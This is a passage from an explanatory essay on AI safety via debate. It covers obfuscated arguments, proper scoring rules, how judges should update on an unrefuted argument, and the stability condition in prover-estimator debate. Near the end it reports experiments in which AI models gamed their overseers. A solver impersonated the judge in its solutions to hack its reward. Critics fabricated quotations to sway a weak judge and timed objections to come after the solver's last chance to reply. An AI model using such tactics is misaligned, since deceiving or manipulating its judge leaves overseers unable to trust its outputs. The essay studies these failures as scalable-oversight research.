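The four rows are equally likely, so each subclaim has a probability of 0.75. Another round of splitting gives eight subclaims, each with a probability of 0.875, and Alice can continue until each one is as probable as she likes, although their conclusion is still false. A judge would notice that a coin has nothing to do with a bridge. The example proves that a valid argument can have a false conclusion even when every subclaim is highly probable, but whether a real judge would be fooled depends on how relevant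 the subclaims look.

Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 subclaims, each with a probability of 1,023/1,024. The table shows the result under each scoring rule as Alice splits.

| Subclaims | Weakest link | Product | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.969 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |

The weakest-link rule makes a claim that both debaters know to be false look almost certain. The product rule does better, giving 0.37, so a judge who accepts only arguments above one half would reject this one. But 0.37 is far too high for an impossible conjunction, and Alice's score rises under both rules as she splits her argument more finely. The contractor's product fell when he listed more conditions at 0.9, but Alice's doesn't, because each round of splitting also halves the uncertainty of every subclaim.

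The product is too high because exactly one subclaim must be false. This is the worst case of dependence, as with the contractor who could pay only nine of his ten suppliers. The chain rule would give Alice the correct score of 0, because if the first 1,023 subclaims are true, the last must be false. But a judge who collects a separate probability for each subclaim misses this dependence.

### Honest arguments are long too

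Barnes and Christiano reject the obvious defence of distrusting any argument that is long, complicated and dependent on every step, because honest arguments in their physics debates also looked like this. Two of the partial trees they published for honest arguments had around 30 nodes each, with less than half written out. A third had more than 20 nodes and had reached a claim simple enough to judge in only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of this tree's nodes, and would then have to rebuild that part of the argument.

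The disagreements at the ends of the branches were also tiny. In the two larger trees, the biggest was between one debater who gave a claim a probability of about 100 percent and another who gave it 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A careful judge who was 95 percent sure of a true claim would have found the dishonest debater's figure closer to her own. The debaters had split a large question that a lay judge couldn't answer into many small ones, but she still couldn't answer those precisely enough to decide between the debaters.

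### Whether a judge could tell them apart

Barnes and Christiano don't expect their own cryptographic example to cause trouble in a real debate. Bob can defend the claim that RSA-2048 is composite by presenting the quick test and a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't find, copying what Bob says about her intervals. But Bob may be able to convince the judge that checking a proof of this kind is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be much stronger evidence against her claim than Bob's failure to find a factor is against his. The judge could also learn to reject arguments that divide a huge range into intervals nobody can search.

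Barnes and Christiano reply that in practice the difference between a sound argument and a flawed one can be much harder to see. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. For every physics question their team studied, they thought it possible to construct a dishonest argument that couldn't be told apart from an honest one. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by going through every node of the argument.

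Obfuscated arguments may not be the only ones that differ from how the debater reached the answer, because an honest expert may also have to argue differently from how she thinks. If she used an intuition that a lay judge doesn't share, she must either justify it or give a longer argument that avoids it.

Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. This is a serious problem for debate, which is supposed to help judges in fields they don't understand. An expert opponent might well find the argument fishy, but he would have to explain why to the judge, and a feeling that comes from solving many problems is hard to defend one step at a time.

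This reply is convincing about the judge, but it rests on Barnes and Christiano's own assessment of their examples. A reader commenting on *Debate update* asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically." If most experts could find the flaws quickly, the problem would be less general than the examples suggest.

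### Small arguments and robust ones

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if choosing branches at random would probably expose a flaw. An argument can meet this condition by being small or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong.

Take 1,024 subclaims again and suppose that the judge checks 30 at random. If a single false subclaim is enough to ruin the argument, she will find it only about 3 percent of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 subclaims are false, as in Adams and Levine's survey of Democrats, 30 checks will expose at least one false subclaim about 95 percent of the time whenever the conclusion is wrong. (Later work on debate turns this kind of robustness into a formal condition, stability.)

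The 2018 theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where a flaw was, so a short debate could settle an argument far too long for anyone to write down. When debaters have limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano think people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters have enough of it to verify. Those may still include conclusions that rest on arguments too long for a person to check unaided.

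Barnes and Christiano doubt that arguments a layperson can check step by step cover enough cases. Experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer, but much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence through steps she can check. For the remaining cases, Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find any flaws, or finding other reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data.

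### Why expanding only the disputed step fails

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) explain why natural ways of organising a debate run into the same problem. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and a person could check each step only if someone expanded it into 1,000 smaller ones. One debater, Alice, could write out all million small steps. The other, Bob, would then point to a false one, and the judge would check only that. Brown-Cohen and Irving have proved that this kind of debate works when the debaters can predict how a person would judge each small step, but a million steps may be too many to write.

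If Bob knows which large step is false, Alice can write only the 1,000 large steps and then expand the one he chooses. Bob then chooses one of the smaller steps for the judge to check, so the debaters write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if some large steps are questions that neither debater can answer, Alice can answer all of them confidently and be wrong about just one. Bob may then need all 1,000 expanded to find the error, which brings the total back to a million. Adding more levels increases both the apparent saving and the work that Bob can't avoid.

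Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob show that Alice is only pretending to know her answers. In the hidden-factor example, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the result. He knows the answer and she doesn't, so he can catch her if she claims that there is none. This works only if Bob can create similar questions with known answers and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

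For some problems, Bob can't create such questions. One of Brown-Cohen and Irving's counterexamples uses a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can efficiently work backwards from output to input. If the task is to find an input that gives one particular output, even inventing a single puzzle with a known solution is hard. Alice might also answer "I don't know" to Bob's test questions. That would count against her only if the judge had reason to think his questions were about as hard as those in the debate, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no general way to establish this.

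## What an unrefuted argument is worth to a debate judge

A debate can end without either side showing that a step is false, and the judge still has to decide it. The simplest rule is to count an unrefuted argument as correct. The judge then needs no probabilities and checks no steps herself, and the rule gives the right answer if the opponent finds every flaw. If he may miss some, she has to work out how strongly his failure to find a flaw supports the argument.

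### What the judges were told to assume

Under the 2020 debate rules of Barnes and colleagues, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the opponent may object to any of them. The debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it, which can make it the subject of the next round. If the debaters have conceded every objection before the rounds run out, the judge decides the debate. She assumes that, for each conceded objection, it is "more likely than not that you would have accepted it as valid" if the debaters had argued about it. She also assumes that there is no obvious objection to the other claims that would probably have convinced her, so the lack of an objection to a claim counts in its favour.

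Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that judges should not update this way. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10 percent chance of winning. He gains by raising any objection with a better than 10 percent chance of success, so many of his objections will be bad. The honest debater challenges an objection only if that gives her a better chance of winning than conceding does. If she would win 90 percent of the time after conceding a bad objection and 85 percent of the time after fighting it, she concedes. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although the judge would have rejected it 85 percent of the time if the debater had fought it. The right assumption depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to assume.

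The 2020 rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects that this makes her accept claims about huge computations until someone refutes them. It proposes that she judge each statement on its merits and score it immediately. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement, gets nothing for conceding, and loses 2 points if the opponent then defeats the reply. A false objection that convinces the judge earns 1 − 2r points on average, where r is the probability that the opponent defeats it. If r is above one half, the debater scores better on average by conceding.

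These payoffs could make a concession informative, because a debater with no honest objection would have a reason to stay silent. But a debater who hears a false claim and expects persuasive lies in reply to an objection would also stay silent, to avoid losing 2 points. In a later note, the essay's author admits having little argument for preferring these payoffs to the usual win or loss.

### How much silence should raise the judge's confidence

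Let c be the probability, before the debate, that all the steps hold. Let d be the probability that the opponent exposes a flaw if there is one. Assume for now that nobody ever refutes a sound argument. An argument can then survive the debate either because it is sound, which has probability c, or because it is flawed and the opponent missed the flaw, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − d). The updated probability is the share of surviving arguments that are sound:

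P(all steps hold, given no refutation) = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))

For the contractor's ten independent conditions, c is 0.35. Out of 1,000 arguments like his, 350 are sound and 650 are flawed. If d is 0.9, the rival firm exposes 585 of the flawed ones and misses 65. That leaves 415 unrefuted arguments, of which 350, or 84 percent, are sound. If d is 0.5, 52 percent of the unrefuted arguments are sound. If d is 0, the board learns nothing from the rival's silence, and the share stays at 35 percent.

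| Independent steps at 0.9 | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

A judge should accept every unrefuted argument outright only if d is 1. The longer the argument, the better the opponent has to be before the judge should accept it. A board that signs whenever the probability that all the conditions hold is above one half should accept the ten unrefuted conditions if d is above about 0.46, but forty only if d is above 0.985.

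Multiplying the conditions' probabilities gives c, and the opponent's silence then raises it. The board can also update each condition before multiplying. Suppose the rival notices each false condition with probability one half, independently of the others. The probability of an unrefuted condition then rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, and ten of them multiply to 0.58. This is higher than the 0.52 in the table because a plan with several false conditions gives the rival several chances to find one, so his chance of exposing a flawed plan is about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for noticing any one false condition.

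The judge can't observe d, because she doesn't see the flaws that the opponent missed. d also depends on her own ability, since showing her a flaw helps only if she recognises it, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. If the rival finds 95 percent of flawed plans but the board understands his objection only 60 percent of the time, d is 0.57. If he then stays silent or fails to convince the board, the probability that the plan is sound rises from 0.35 to only 0.56.

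Researchers can estimate d by running debates whose correct answers they know. But a dishonest debater will prefer arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Suppose opponents expose 90 percent of ordinary mistakes but only 1 percent of the flaws in obfuscated arguments. A judge who relied on the 90 percent figure would raise her confidence in an unrefuted argument from 0.35 to 0.84. If the debater uses only obfuscated arguments when she is wrong, the judge's confidence should stay at 0.35.

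The assumption that nobody refutes a sound argument can also fail. If the opponent talks the judge out of a sound argument with probability f, the formula becomes

c(1 − f) / (c(1 − f) + (1 − c)(1 − d))

With c at 0.35, d at 0.9 and f at 0.5, a surviving argument is sound with probability 0.73 instead of 0.84. About 23 percent of the arguments that the judge believes were refuted are sound. If f equals d, the opponent is just as persuasive against sound arguments as against flawed ones, and the outcome carries no information about whether an argument is sound.

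### Checking steps at random

A judge who doesn't trust the opponent to find flaws can check some of the steps herself. Suppose a decomposition ends in 1,000 claims small enough to check, exactly one of which might be false. If she checks 50 at random, she has a 5 percent chance of checking that one. If she finds no error, her confidence that all the claims are true should rise only from 0.35 to 0.36.

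Random checks are far more useful when the conclusion can survive some errors. The judge needs 29 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding an error if defeating the conclusion takes a hundred false claims, 258 if it takes ten, and 950 if it takes one.

A debate becomes a random check when Bob has to guess which half of Alice's argument contains an error. Barnes and colleagues note that each guess puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach. Bob will probably find none if the number of rounds is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. For 16 errors among 1,024 claims, that logarithm is 4, and Bob's chance of reaching an error after ten rounds is 1.6 percent.

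The judge's own mistakes also limit how reliable random checks can be. If she wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, independently each time, a sound argument will fail at least one of fifty checks about 40 percent of the time. She could reject fewer sound arguments by allowing one failed check, but she would then also accept an argument whose only false claim she had found.

### Scoring the debaters' probabilities

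A debater can state a probability instead of declaring a claim true or false. Barnes and Christiano found that the obvious way to judge these numbers, which is to find out whether the claim is true and give the win to whoever was closer, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. Honest Bob says 98 percent and dishonest Alice says 99.99 percent. Alice wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time. Training a model to win as often as possible would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

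The exaggeration is small at each step but has a large effect over a long argument. A hundred independent steps have a 99 percent chance of all holding if each has a probability of 0.9999, but only a 13 percent chance if each has a probability of 0.98.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is to give the debaters a score and train them to maximise its average, not their number of wins. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who gave a claim probability q scores ln q if it is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. If the claim's actual probability is p, the expected score is

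p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so a debater does best on average by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Bob's lead over Alice is then:

- If the claim is true: ln(0.98/0.9999) ≈ −0.020
- If the claim is false: ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.298
- On average: 0.98 × (−0.020) + 0.02 × 5.298 ≈ 0.086

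The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. Out of a hundred such claims, Bob loses a little on about 98 and gains a lot on the other two.

Bob may have to wait for that gain. A run of 34 independent claims like this one has an even chance of being entirely true, in which case Alice finishes ahead. Bob's expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation only after about 300 claims. The rule can therefore work well over a long training run and still favour the wrong debater in a single debate.

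Proper scoring rules also differ greatly in how much they reward accuracy near certainty. The Brier score penalises a debater by the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Honest reporting still gets the best average score, but Bob's average advantage over Alice is only (0.9999 − 0.98)², or about 0.0004. This gives debaters little incentive to distinguish between two probabilities that lead to such different conclusions over a hundred steps.

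Every scoring rule needs an outcome to score against, and in a debate that outcome is usually the judge's own verdict. Debaters therefore learn to predict the judge. If she is wrong about 1 percent of claims at random, a debater should state about 97 percent for a claim that has a 98 percent chance of being true. This does little harm when her errors are random and rare, but if she reliably believes some falsehood, the scoring rule rewards debaters for agreeing with it.

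Scoring the steps accurately doesn't settle the conclusion. The board also has to ask the contractor for a probability that the whole plan holds, and score that.

A model can have trouble learning to give honest probabilities even when a proper scoring rule makes them the best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had one language model break answers about long texts into subclaims and used the Brier score to train another to estimate each subclaim's probability. The estimates didn't reliably improve. In a sample debate, they stayed near 0.5 at every level, although the model was given the text. Guan and Hou used small models (at most 8 billion parameters), short debates and noisy labels from other AI models, and they don't think the result refutes the theory.

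### When disputing a step costs something

Barnes and Christiano also let a debater give up a small part of her score to choose which claim the debate examines next. If neither debater does, the debate ends. They introduced this rule to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, but it also gives silence a more exact meaning, which is that the opponent expects to gain less from choosing the next claim than the points she would give up.

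That can leave a large disagreement unspoken. Suppose the fee is 0.1 nats, and Alice gives each of a hundred independent steps a probability of 0.9999 while Bob gives each 0.98. Bob expects to gain 0.086 nats by disputing any one step, which is less than the fee, so he disputes none of them. Yet he gives the whole argument a 13 percent chance of holding, while Alice gives it 99 percent. If the rules let him dispute her figure for the whole argument, he will, because he expects to gain about 3.6 nats. A judge who wants to learn from silence in a long debate should therefore make sure that the opponent could have challenged the probability of the whole argument as well as that of each step.

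### Making each answer depend on the earlier ones

Multiplying separate probabilities also fails when the steps are related. In the formal-logic example, exactly one of Alice's four subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Bob can honestly give each subclaim a 3/4 chance of being true, but multiplying those chances gives a 0.32 probability that all four are true, which is impossible.

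Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to have both debaters answer each of Alice's questions on the assumption that her earlier answers were right. This is the chain rule applied to a debate. Bob gives the first subclaim 3/4. If it is true, the false one is among the other three, so he gives the second 2/3. If the first two are true, he gives the third 1/2. If the first three are true, the fourth must be false, so he gives it 0. The product is now correct:

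3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0

Bob can therefore tell the judge that the argument fails even if he doesn't know where. He can also get a higher score than Alice. Suppose Alice gives each subclaim 0.99, and the judge checks them in order until she finds the false one. Bob's answers gave each of the four possible locations of the flaw a probability of 1/4, while Alice's gave each about 0.01. He therefore finishes about 3.2 nats ahead wherever the flaw is.

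This is harder to use in a long argument. With 1,024 subclaims and one flaw, Bob gives the first subclaim a probability of 0.999 and the 512th 0.998. His probabilities fall to 0.9 only at the tenth subclaim from the end, then reach 1/2 at the second-to-last and 0 at the last. Almost all the disagreement is about the final subclaims, whatever order Alice put them in. If the judge checks an early one, she will probably find that it is true and that both debaters expected this.

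The judge could go straight to the last subclaim, but she would have to assume that all the others are true. In the example of the 617-digit number, Alice's last subclaim is that the final interval contains no factor. Bob gives this a probability of 0 if the earlier intervals contain none, because he knows that the number has a factor somewhere. To decide who is right, the judge has to determine whether the number is prime, which is the question the debate began with. Conditional answers state the disagreement correctly but don't narrow it. Barnes and Christiano had already adopted conditional answers when they reported that their rules did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

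The rules differ in what they ask of the judge and in the arguments that defeat them:

| Rule | What the judge needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if unrefuted | An opponent who finds every flaw | Flaws the opponent can't locate |
| Update on silence | Estimates of c and d | Debaters who choose arguments with a low d |
| Check steps at random | Time for many checks | Conclusions that one false step can defeat |
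| Score separate probabilities | A reliable verdict on the claims she scores | Steps that fail together or exclude each other |
| Score conditional probabilities | The same, assuming the earlier answers | Disagreements that move to a claim she can't check |

### Unchallenged claims in recent training experiments

In recent experiments, AI models have replaced both human debaters and human judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer was correct. When the solver had no opponent, it learned to exploit the judge. It wrote comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and was doing this almost every time by 60 percent of the way through training. The judge accepted claims the solver hadn't justified,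 and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. A solver trained on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on an unassisted judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. This is good evidence that an AI judge gives unopposed arguments too much credit, at least in mathematics.

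But the judge soon could no longer rely on the critic's silence as evidence. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution, so it never gained by conceding. It conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend this design by comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. Only the solver's first answer will be used after training, so they want it to survive the harshest attack. Under this design the critic will always raise objections, so the judge has to learn from how good they are.

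AI judges don't do that reliably. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics without a limit won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

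Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In results from July 2026, a weak judge in that experiment rejected many more correct solutions as training went on. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and wrong in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. Early agreement from such a critic is no evidence that the solution is sound. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes borrowing the ban on new arguments in closing speeches from school debating competitions. In the discussion below it, a debate researcher adds that concessions make little sense in this kind of debate unless the critic gets some reward for them.

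Some experiments don't allow concessions. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned position, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that a debater keeps objecting.

A real flaw can also go unrecognised because of how the critic presents it. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debates by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with a judge. On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked most reduced accuracy without a critic, but not with one. But the critics had no private reasoning, so they often announced and withdrew several flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had grown suspicious of the critics. In the formula, this lowers d even though the critic found the flaw.

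The most direct evidence about d comes from debates in which the critic is free to agree with the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model answer programming problems and logic puzzles, and had a critic say whether each answer was right. In three of the five pairs of debater and judge models they tested, the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers with a critic than when the first model argued alone. The drop was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about equally often in both cases.

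Experiments like this one measure d, because the share of wrong answers that a judge endorses is 1 − d. Suppose the judge endorses 40 percent of wrong answers without a critic and 31 percent with one, and never rejects a right answer. If an answer has a 0.35 chance of being right beforehand, the judge's endorsement raises that to 0.57 without a critic and 0.63 with one, so even with the critic, an endorsed answer still has a 0.37 chance of being wrong.

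In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and once it had spoken, the judge checked the arguments less often and relied on the critic's opinion instead. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers, concludes that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. It recommends testing beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The wrong answers were also the first model's unintentional mistakes, so d measured this way is probably higher than it would be for an argument that a debater has built to hide its flaw.

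## Prover-estimator debate and the stability condition

An obfuscated argument wins a debate because the opponent has to point to the false step and can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate that removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability, and Alice must then show where his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument, she can't do this and loses. The paper came out in June 2025, and a July 2026 revision corrected its central definition.

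*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares a dishonest Alice to a programmer who has put all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure the function has bugs without being able to name one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In the older kind of debate, the programmer would win. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer assigns low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer has to find a probability that is unreasonably low.

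### The rounds and the payments

The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false.
2. Bob gives the probability that it is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Alice receives a small opening payment if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
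4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which is a probability for every combination of true and false. This implies a new probability for the claim they came from.
5. If the new probability differs from Bob's old one in the direction Alice named, Bob pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
6. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, with the probability Bob gave it, and they go back to step 3.
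7. When the remaining claim is small enough, Alice again says which way Bob's probability is wrong, and a human judge decides whether the claim is true. The verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

The effect of a given error on a debater's payoff grows by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 4 and two rounds of splitting, the opening payoff is 1/64. Bob then loses 1/16 of an error's size in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and all of it when the judge rules. Since the verdict carries the most weight, a debater can't make up for being wrong there by doing well earlier.

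### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims something that both debaters know to be false. She supports it with ten subclaims, all of which she needs. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0, so the draw always comes out false and Alice gets no opening payment. She says that 0 is too low. Bob then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His distribution gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 but still gives the conjunction a probability of 0, so nobody pays. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low. If the judge now rules, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. She would also average zero by saying "too high".

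Bob could not have done this with ten separate estimates. If he had said the subclaims were independent, his estimates would have implied a probability of 0.349 for the main claim, and Alice would have earned a reward because this contradicted his earlier estimate of 0.

A joint distribution over subclaims doubles in size with each subclaim added. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and twenty have more than a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow Bob computing power that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice can't break a claim into thousands of pieces at once.

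In this example, Bob's ignorance is simple enough to state exactly. In general, he needs good probabilities for questions he can't answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist. They start with arbitrary estimates, look for a way Alice's strategy could gain from them, correct the estimates to remove that gain, and repeat. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can gain only a small amount from the remaining errors, even though the estimates may still be far from the truth on particular questions.

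Each correction in this proof uses the true answers, which nobody has, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof does show that a good enough Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, but training would have to find him some other way.

The argument also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. If only Alice knew where the flaw was, she could pick a subclaim she knew to be true and gain 0.1 every time. When a reader raised this case in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving answered that the debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the result won't hold if Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him.

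### How far small errors can spread

An honest Alice, by contrast, is making a true claim and needs to profit when Bob doubts it. Whether she can do so depends on how much doubt about the main claim Bob can create with small doubts about the subclaims.

A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability without regard to the other subclaims. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, Bob's distribution gives the wrong answer about the claim being decomposed with probability at most ρε whenever his marginal probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (0 or 1). This limit must hold even if Bob arranges his errors to do the most damage.

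Suppose the claim needs all of its q subclaims, and all are true. Bob can give each subclaim a probability ε of being false and say that no two fail together. The conjunction then fails with probability qε, or with certainty once qε reaches 1, so ρ = q. This is the uncertainty-sum bound again. For a chain of a hundred steps, ρ is 100, and a doubt of 0.01 about each step is enough to make Bob certain that the chain fails.

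If any one of the q true subclaims would establish the claim by itself, the claim fails only if all of them are false. Bob gives each a probability of at most ε of being false, so he can't give more than ε to all of them being false. Therefore ρ = 1 for any q.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' third case, the claim is that most studies of some question are favourable, and two thirds of them are. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and the claim fails if at least ten of these turn out not to be. Bob can divide the 40 into four groups of ten and say that all ten studies in a group are wrong together with probability ε, and that no two groups are ever wrong at once. The claim then fails with probability 4ε. He can't make failure any more likely, because if each of the 40 studies is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of errors is 40ε, and each failure requires at least ten. So ρ = 4,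 and it would still be 4 with 600 studies.

| Claim above | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Most doubt Bob can create with doubts of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 true subclaims hold | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| At least one of 100 true subclaims holds | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Most of 60 studies are favourable, when 40 are | 10 | 4 | 0.04 |

Adams and Levine's telephone survey fits the same pattern. At least 100 of its thousand reports must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

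The value of ρ also depends on which subclaims are true. If exactly one step in a chain of a hundred is false, the chain fails, and Bob can make it seem to hold only by being wrong about that step. Therefore ρ is 1 when Alice argues that this chain fails, but 100 when she argues that a sound chain of the same length holds.

This quantity was already known in the study of functions with true-or-false inputs, where a block is a set of inputs that would change the output if they all changed together. The block sensitivity is the largest number of blocks such that no two share an input. In the example of the 60 studies, it is four. Fractional block sensitivity lets blocks overlap and gives each one a weight. It is the largest total weight possible when the weights of the blocks containing any one input add up to at most 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly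 when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

The fractions matter when blocks have to overlap. Suppose a claim needs two of three subclaims, and all three are true. Any two subclaims form a block, but every two blocks overlap, so the block sensitivity is 1. If each pair gets a weight of one half, every subclaim has a total weight of 1 and the weights add up to 1.5. Bob can use the same arrangement by saying that each pair fails with probability 0.05. Each subclaim then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and the main claim fails with probability 0.15.

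### What an honest prover earns

Stability also sets the factor by which the payments grow. Suppose ρ is 4, Alice truthfully says that the main claim is true, and Bob gives it only 0.4. His error is 0.6. To stay consistent in the next round, he must be wrong by at least 0.15 about some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. In the round after that, he must be wrong by at least 0.0375 about something, and then the judge rules. Bob can give up the lie at any of these points:

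| Where Bob's numbers return to the truth | His error until then | Weight of the payment | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of splitting | 0.6 | 1/16 | 0.0375 |
| Second round of splitting | 0.15 | 1/4 | 0.0375 |
| The judge's verdict | 0.0375 | 1 | 0.0375 |

Understating the main claim saved Bob 0.6/64, or about 0.009, on the opening payment. He loses four times that much whenever the truth is revealed, so he would have done better to be honest. The payments have to grow by a factor of at least ρ because Bob can shrink his largest error by that factor in each round.

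The first half of the main theorem, called completeness, applies when Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her decomposition is ρ-stable. If she is honest, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. In the example, this minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016.

The second half, soundness, limits the average reward of every other Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who keeps it to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. In the example, an Alice who answers 70 percent of questions correctly would earn at most about 0.011, before the margin.

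Suppose Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then learns his best reply to it, as in a Stackelberg game. Together the two halves imply that, under the same conditions, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly if she does about as well as she can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

These results describe averages over many questions. A judge can't use them to tell which debater is right in a particular debate, and a dishonest Alice will sometimes be lucky. Li and colleagues designed their later protocol to give worst-case guarantees at an equilibrium where each debater's strategy is best whatever the other does.

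### How a true argument can lose

Stability appears only in the first half of the theorem. A sound argument with a hundred necessary steps shows why. Suppose the payments assume a ρ of 4, and there is one round of splitting before the judge rules, so the opening payment is 1/16. Bob gives the true main claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the hundred steps is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His numbers are consistent, so he pays nothing for them. Alice picks a step, which he has given a probability of 0.99, and earns 0.01 when the judge finds it true. An honest Bob would have paid her 1/16, or about 0.06, so Bob gained by lying.

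Bob would give the same answers to a dishonest Alice who had hidden one false step among the hundred. She would earn 0 on average, which is hard to tell apart from 0.01.

Raising the payment factor to 100 makes Bob's lie unprofitable, because the opening payment is then 1/10,000 and he still loses 0.01 at the verdict. But Alice now earns only 1/10,000 for being right when Bob is honest, and training would need a great many debates to detect such a small reward.

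Rejecting false arguments doesn't require stability, because Bob's strategy in the second half works for any decomposition, including one that Alice has deliberately made unstable. An unstable argument therefore gets little or no reward, whether it is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. That is fair as long as people treat a low score as "no answer". A developer who took a low score to mean that the claim was false would wrongly reject true claims whose many-step proofs are unstable.

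### Splitting a proof in half

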